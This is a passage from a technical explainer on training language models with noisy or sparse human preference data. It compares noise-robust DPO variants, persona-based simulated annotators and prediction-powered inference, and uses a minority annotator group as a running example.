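Part of this pattern reflects the amount of data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only about 260 responses on which everyone agreed. Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because both leave at most one rating per response, and averaging did much better. Majority voting hardly improved on taking a single person's rating. Ali and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that disagreement carries useful information. But they measured toxicity, so the experiment does not test whether a model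 trained on all ratings represents minority views better.

### Training methods that correct for noise

Several versions of DPO try to correct for flipped choices. Two of them assume a single flip rate e for the whole dataset. Conservative DPO (cDPO) mixes the usual loss with the loss for the reversed choice, in proportions 1 − e and e. Robust DPO (rDPO) instead uses

[(1 − e) × loss as recorded − e × loss if reversed] / (1 − 2e)

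On average, this equals the loss on error-free data, and it has the same divisor as the correction for a share. Neither method identifies which answers are wrong.

Reliability-Weighted DPO (RW-DPO), from Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, does try. It gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1. If the model assigns the recorded choice a probability p, the method treats the chance of seeing that choice as

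w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

Each comparison has a weight. Training uses the annotator's choice as recorded at a weight of 1, ignores it at one half and reverses it at 0. The procedure begins with ordinary DPO. Comparisons then keep a weight of 1 unless the fitted model's preference strongly contradicts the annotator's choice, in which case they get lower weights. The model is then trained again with the new weights.

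Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how accurately anyone can detect a flipped choice from a single answer. If a choice is equally likely beforehand to be flipped or correct, even a judge who knew the true reward gap d would misclassify it with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|), where e is here the base of natural logarithms. This probability is 30% for a gap of 0.85 and 0.7% for a gap of 5. Detection works worst when gaps are small, as they are in ordinary differences of opinion.

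They then fine-tuned a small language model on 19,852 comparisons with some labels flipped at random. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped data.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
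| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO performed well despite the flipped labels, but it was poor at identifying them. It flagged about 30% of the flipped comparisons and 11–13% of the correct ones, so at least half of its flags were wrong. PLC-DPO, which sorts comparisons into clean, flipped and tied, applied its corrections to flipped and correct comparisons alike, yet its win rate was just as high. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO on data without flipped labels. Much of their advantage may therefore come from training less hard on surprising choices, whether or not those choices are errors.

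That would hurt group B, because the pooled model favours the franker response on end-of-life care and so contradicts 75% of group B's choices and 30% of everyone else's. If the contradictions were strong enough to pass the method's cut-off, group B would lose far more of its influence than other people would. At a weight of one half, only the group's choices for the franker response would still count, so the group would appear to favour frankness unanimously. In the language model tests, flagged comparisons kept weights above one half, so group B would lose less influence. A group that differs from the majority in one context produces flips that depend on features of the comparison, and Luo and colleagues warn that their method can fail when a minority of flips depends on such features.

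A developer can check whether a method for finding mistakes is flagging real disagreement by comparing the share of answers it flags in each group. If it flags one group's answers much more often, and members of that group make the same choices when they repeat the flagged comparisons, the flags mark disagreement.

BA-DPO takes a different approach by modelling each annotator's leaning towards a named attribute, such as length. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a term to the reward gap for annotator k:

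gap = r(A) − r(B) + θₖ × (δ(A) − δ(B))

Here δ is 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and θₖ is the annotator's bias towards the attribute. The language model learns r, while θₖ accounts for the bias.

We can't tell from annotators' choices alone how much of a leaning they share is bias. As with the effects in a multilevel model, the data determine only the differences between annotators, and only if shared comparisons link them. By default, the trained model uses the attribute at roughly the same rate as the starting model, though a developer can set another target. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of target normative.

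One test of BA-DPO used responses signed with names typical of different groups, judged by 60 simulated annotators with known biases. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of signing with a woman's name from about 0.5 to 0.96, and BA-DPO removed 89–95% of that shift. In a test with 227 real annotators, BA-DPO removed about half of the length that ordinary DPO had added. A simpler version assumes that all annotators have the same bias, and its predictions were no better than chance for simulated annotators whose bias about the race suggested by the name was opposite to the majority's.

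BA-DPO would treat group B's preference as error if the developer declared frankness on end-of-life care to be a bias. The individual terms would absorb the majority's gap of 0.85 and group B's gap of −1.10, and the model would keep its original level of frankness for everyone. If the developer declared nothing, the method would reduce to ordinary DPO and the model would learn the majority's preference. Declaring the bias could still be useful for measurement, because the fitted terms would put group B 1.95 below everyone else. The developer would have to declare frankness for end-of-life care alone, since a single θₖ for frankness in all contexts would average the difference away.

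## Using language models' predictions to support thin human data

A developer with only four comparisons from group B on end-of-life care could ask a language model to predict how the group would judge thousands more. The developer could replace annotators with simulated ones by treating these predictions as group B's own judgments. This requires nobody from group B but fails if the model is wrong about the group. Alternatively, the developer could use the predictions as auxiliary data and correct the model's errors with the group's own answers. This works even when the model is wrong, though a bad model adds little.

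### Simulated annotators

The usual way to simulate an annotator is a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as, for example, a woman aged 50–54 with a college degree. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* tests persona prompts on 1,000 politeness ratings and 1,000 offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN. GPT-5.2, since superseded, rated the same texts, and the researchers checked how often 95% intervals based on its ratings contained the human average for each age group.

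On offensiveness, the persona intervals contained the human average in none of 20 trials for people aged 35–49, 15% of trials for those aged 50 and over, and 25% for those under 35. The large number of predictions made the intervals narrow, but they were centred too far from the human average, and more simulated ratings would only have narrowed them further. On politeness, the same method's intervals contained the human average in 85% of trials for the oldest group and at least 95% for the others. Without human answers, a developer couldn't tell whether its intervals were reliable.

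Showing the model ten real ratings usually worked better than giving it a persona. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the average error on offensiveness was 48.4 percentage points with personas and 5.3 with examples.

Models predict more accurately when asked about a group than about an imagined individual. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked GPT models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They compared the estimates with the judgements of at least 50 members of the relevant group, for 120 comments in all. A single model estimate was more accurate than a single person's guess about the group, even when that person belonged to it. For women's judgements, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

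That is a lower bar than it may seem. A model can answer "40%", while a woman who gives her own view can only answer yes or no. If half of women find a comment toxic, the average of four answers has a standard error of 25 percentage points, the same as for group B's four comparisons. In general, the model's estimate beats the average of k independent answers when

(model's bias)² + variance of the model's estimate < p(1 − p) / k

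where p is the true share. The right-hand side shrinks as k grows, so a biased model eventually loses to a large enough sample from the group. The comparison also applies to one comment at a time. When a developer averages over many comments, the sampling errors of different annotators cancel, but any bias that the model repeats from comment to comment does not.

Amin and colleagues conclude that models have the advantage when the group is broad, when there are few human answers, or when the only people available are outsiders guessing about the group. The advantage shrinks for narrow and rare groups. In the DICES safety data, one model's error rose steadily as the researchers added characteristics to the description of a group, and it was generally higher for less common ethnic groups. People also predicted how non-binary people's judgements of each comment would differ from men's better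 than most models did. Group B is a poor candidate for simulation because it is small and has an unusual preference in one context.

Asking a model to reason first often made its estimates worse. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, models tended to stop estimating how people would judge a comment and apply a definition of toxicity instead.

### The prediction-powered estimator

Prediction-powered inference combines many predictions with a few human answers. The model predicts the answer to N comparisons that nobody in the group has judged, and to n comparisons that group members have judged. The estimate is

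mean prediction over the N + mean of (human answer − prediction) over the n

Suppose the developer has 2,000 end-of-life pairs and members of group B judge 500 of them, chosen at random. The model predicts that the group would choose the franker response in 60% of the judged pairs and 60% of the other 1,500, but group members chose it in only 25% of the judged pairs. The correction is therefore −35 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 60% to 25%. A model that predicted 90% for both sets would need a correction of −65 points and give the same estimate.

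The predictions can be this bad without biasing the estimate because the estimator adds their average over one set of comparisons and subtracts their average over the other. If both sets represent the same population, the two averages cancel in expectation, leaving the expected human answer. Like a synthetic estimate, the predictions come from outside the cell, but here the cell's own data remove the bias.

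The cancellation depends on how people and pairs enter the sample. If some are more likely to be selected than others, the developer can weight each human-minus-prediction gap by the inverse of its selection probability, but only if it knows that probability. Suppose 25% of group B's members prefer frank answers and are twice as likely as the rest to accept the job, but the developer doesn't know this. They would make up 40% of the annotators, and the estimate would also be 40% unless the predictions differed between the two kinds of member.

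*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) gives a version for weighted surveys. Both files must represent the same population after weighting and measure people's characteristics in the same way. If they do, the estimates approach the true values as the samples grow, but the method does not correct for people who refuse to take part.

### When predictions improve precision

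An unbiased estimate can still be less precise than the human answers alone. The variance of the prediction-powered estimate is

Var(prediction) / N + Var(human answer − prediction) / n

The first term is small when N is large. The second is smaller than the variance of the plain human average only if the predictions are close enough to individual answers. When each response wins half the time, a human choice has a variance of 0.25, and the variance of the gap between choice and prediction equals the model's error rate. Using a model that predicts 75% of choices correctly therefore does not reduce the variance of the estimate, and using a less accurate one increases it.

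The remedy is to scale the predictions by a number λ between 0 and 1:

λ × mean prediction + mean of (human answer − λ × prediction)

The developer ignores the model when λ = 0. With the best λ and a very large N, the effective sample size is n / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in people's choices that the predictions explain. The 75% accurate model has an R² of 0.25, so using its predictions is equivalent to collecting a third more human comparisons.

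A gain of a third would make group B's four comparisons as informative as about 5.3. To make them as informative as 104, the model would need an R² of 0.96. Four answers are also far too few to choose λ. A model that follows the majority's taste and always predicts the franker response has an R² of zero within group B, so the corrected estimate is exactly the average of the group's own answers.

### Gains in real surveys

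In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) had four language models simulate answers to three American survey questions. One asked roughly 8,500 people what they had eaten in the past day. The other two, one about people's standard of living and one about the Supreme Court, each went to roughly 650 to 700 people. The researchers gave the models demographic profiles, gave them personas based on people's past answers, or fine-tuned them on survey data. They then used 100 human answers to correct each estimate.

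Without correction, the four methods had average errors of 35–86% of the true value. Reusing the previous day's food intake and giving random answers to the opinion questions did better, with an average error of 24%. With correction and the best λ, the average errors fell to 3–5%.

Most of that improvement comes from having 100 human answers, whose plain average is already unbiased. The chosen values of λ averaged 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the estimator gave the models' predictions little weight. The gain in effective sample size is a fairer measure of the models' contribution. It averaged 1–7% across the methods and reached 14% for diet with personas. With λ fixed at 1, every method lost precision, by 32–43% on average.

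Developers can also improve the model by fine-tuning it on human answers, but they should not use the same answers again for correction. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers on diet between the two uses. Bias was lowest when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using 800 for fine-tuning gave the largest gain in precision, but that result was very uncertain and came with more bias.

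Applying one correction to everybody can harm a subgroup, so a useful correction has to come from the group's own answers. In the diet survey, a single correction reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. The error for group B would be much larger. If the model predicted that 70% of every group would choose the franker response, and 68.2% of all human answers did so, a single correction would lower every group's estimate by 1.8 points, and group B's estimate would be 68.2% instead of 25%.

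Wei and Zhu ran a larger test on 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey and 46 health questions from the National Health Interview Survey. Their auxiliary files were census survey records for more than three million people, with demographic details but no answers to the questions.

| Source of predictions | Gain in effective sample size, health | Gain in effective sample size, opinions |
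|---|---|---|
| Statistical models trained on earlier years | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Statistical models trained on other respondents in the same year | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

The largest gains, around 35%, were for questions such as self-rated health, which follows age and income closely. Gains were small for many social and political attitudes. They were also usually smaller for regression coefficients, such as the difference between two groups, than for averages, which matters to a developer who wants to know how much group B differs from everyone else.

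Language models are more useful when a question is new. GPT-5-mini's predictions of self-rated health had a correlation of 0.44 with people's answers, about the same as a statistical model trained on 1,000 respondents. When the statistical model was trained on 100 respondents, its correlation was 0.33.

Preference data may allow larger gains than these surveys, because the model can use the two responses as well as the annotator's profile. A developer can also build a large auxiliary file at little cost by generating response pairs for logged prompts. But the gain depends on the R² within group B, which may be low even when good predictions for the majority make the overall R² high. Wei and Zhu warn that very small cells make the correction unstable and the intervals unreliable.

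### Sampling people whom the model predicts badly

The correction is least precise where human answers are few and predictions are poor. Perspective-Driven Inference, the method introduced in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations*, collects more answers there:

1. Collect 100 human ratings at random.
2. Train a second model to predict the language model's squared error from an annotator's demographics.
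3. Collect another 100 ratings in three batches, giving annotators with higher predicted errors a higher chance of selection, and retrain the second model after each batch.
4. Calculate a prediction-powered estimate for each group, weighting ratings by the inverse of their selection probabilities.

The developer sets the probabilities in the third step and so knows them. Giving everyone a small equal chance keeps every probability above zero.

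The researchers compared this with prediction-powered inference on 200 randomly drawn ratings. The average number of ratings from people aged 50 and over rose from 9.2 to 12.2 on politeness and from 21.6 to 25.8 on offensiveness. The table gives the average error in percentage points over 20 trials.

| Age group | Politeness, random sampling | Politeness, error-guided sampling | Offensiveness, random sampling | Offensiveness, error-guided sampling |
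|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 2.93 | 5.51 | 2.38 | 7.31 |
| 35–49 | 2.49 | 4.58 | 3.57 | 5.57 |
| 50 and over | 13.63 | 11.23 | 5.64 | 5.24 |
| Average of the three | 6.35 | 7.10 | 3.86 | 6.04 |

The researchers present the method as a way to improve predictions for the groups that a model predicts worst, while making the average somewhat worse. On politeness, a developer who cares most about the worst-predicted group might accept that trade, because the largest error in the table fell from 13.63 to 11.23. On offensiveness, the largest error rose from 5.64 to 7.31 and was now for the youngest group, so the method failed by that standard too.

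The gains are also less certain than the losses. If the errors are roughly normal, the average error over 20 trials has a standard error of about 17% of its value. The 2.4-point improvement for older people on politeness is smaller than its standard error of about 3 points, while the 4.9-point increase in error for the youngest group on offensiveness is nearly four times its standard error.

The younger groups lost accuracy probably because their ratings had unequal weights. The drop in their number of ratings was too small to explain the loss. On offensiveness, people under 35 gave 85.1 ratings on average instead of 87.0, which should raise the error by about 1%, yet the error tripled. The selection probabilities also depended on characteristics such as gender and education, so some ratings within an age group counted for much more than others. Sampling in proportion to the squared error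 makes the weights more unequal than Neyman allocation would, since that method uses the square root of the squared error. A developer could avoid most of the problem by setting a quota for each age group and giving everyone in the group the same chance of selection.

Error-guided sampling can help only if the model's errors differ between groups. The researchers examined three more datasets, on irony, sarcasm and hate speech, and found no clear difference in any after correcting for the number of tests. They tried the method only on sarcasm, where the gap was widest. Black annotators supplied 31.7 ratings instead of 22.9, and the error for that group fell from 8.67 to 8.21 points, but the average error across ethnic groups rose from 8.59 to 9.51. The researchers recommend using the first random ratings to check whether the model's errors differ between groups before choosing the method.

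That check would probably miss group B. A hundred random annotators would include about four of its members, and a model that predicts errors from demographics alone can't detect a problem confined to end-of-life care. A developer who already suspects the problem can oversample the cell.

### From corrected averages to training

All these estimators correct an average, but a reward model learns from individual comparisons. In the earlier example, the language model predicted that group B would choose the franker response in 900 of the 1,500 unjudged pairs, when the true number is about 375. The correction lowers the total by about 525 but doesn't identify which 525 labels to change.

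Training also minimises an average, so a developer can correct the loss instead. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same formula to DPO:

mean loss on AI labels + mean of (loss on human label − loss on AI label) over human-labelled comparisons

They add weights when different models wrote the responses in the two datasets. In most of their tests, they made "AI labels" by randomly reversing 40% of the true labels, and restored the true labels for a fifth of the data. In the last row of the table, a weaker language model supplied the AI labels and a stronger one supplied the labels used in place of human labels.

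| Task | Win rate, ordinary DPO on mixed labels | Win rate, corrected DPO | Win rate, DPO on all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weaker model as annotator | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The corrected loss recovers much of the performance lost to the wrong labels. But the study did not train a model on only the fifth of the data with true labels, so we can't tell how much the AI labels contributed. For estimating an average, labels that are wrong 40% of the time have an R² of 0.04 and would add at most about 4% to the effective sample size.

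In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did include that comparison for models that generate images, which they scored with PickScore, an automatic predictor of human preference. The larger of their two image models scored 22.57 after training on 1,250 human comparisons. Adding 3,750 corrected AI labels raised the score to 22.83, almost the same as the 22.84 from 5,000 human comparisons. Those labels came from a model that agreed with people about 80% of the time. Labels from a model that agreed only about half the time did not improve the score. But with the smaller image model, both sets of labels raised the score by about the same amount, so some of that gain must come from something other than the information in the labels.

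Pham and colleagues also show that the corrected loss is equivalent to giving each comparison a new target label. Code a choice of the first response as 1 and of the second as 0. A comparison without a human answer keeps its AI label. One with a human answer gets

AI label + (all comparisons / human-labelled comparisons) × (human answer − AI label)

If people have judged a quarter of the data, the multiplier is 4. The target is then 4 when the AI label is 0 and the person chose the first response, and −3 in the opposite case. These targets make the average loss correct, but neither is a possible probability. With a target of 4 and a reward gap of m, the loss is log(1 + e^m) − 4m, which keeps falling as m grows. A network flexible enough to fit single comparisons could therefore lower its loss without limit by widening the gap on the few comparisons that people corrected, while still fitting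 the wrong AI labels on similar ones. Pham and colleagues rely on each correction spreading to similar pairs. As with survey weights, that is more plausible when training is short.

Neither study tested groups of annotators who disagree. Even a perfect correction of the pooled loss would only restore the pooled reward gap of 0.76. To learn group B's gap of −1.10, the developer would need a separate corrected loss based on that group's comparisons. If group B judged 500 of the 2,000 end-of-life pairs, the multiplier would be 4. If it judged only four, the multiplier would be 500, and a single mistaken click could produce a target of 500 or −499.
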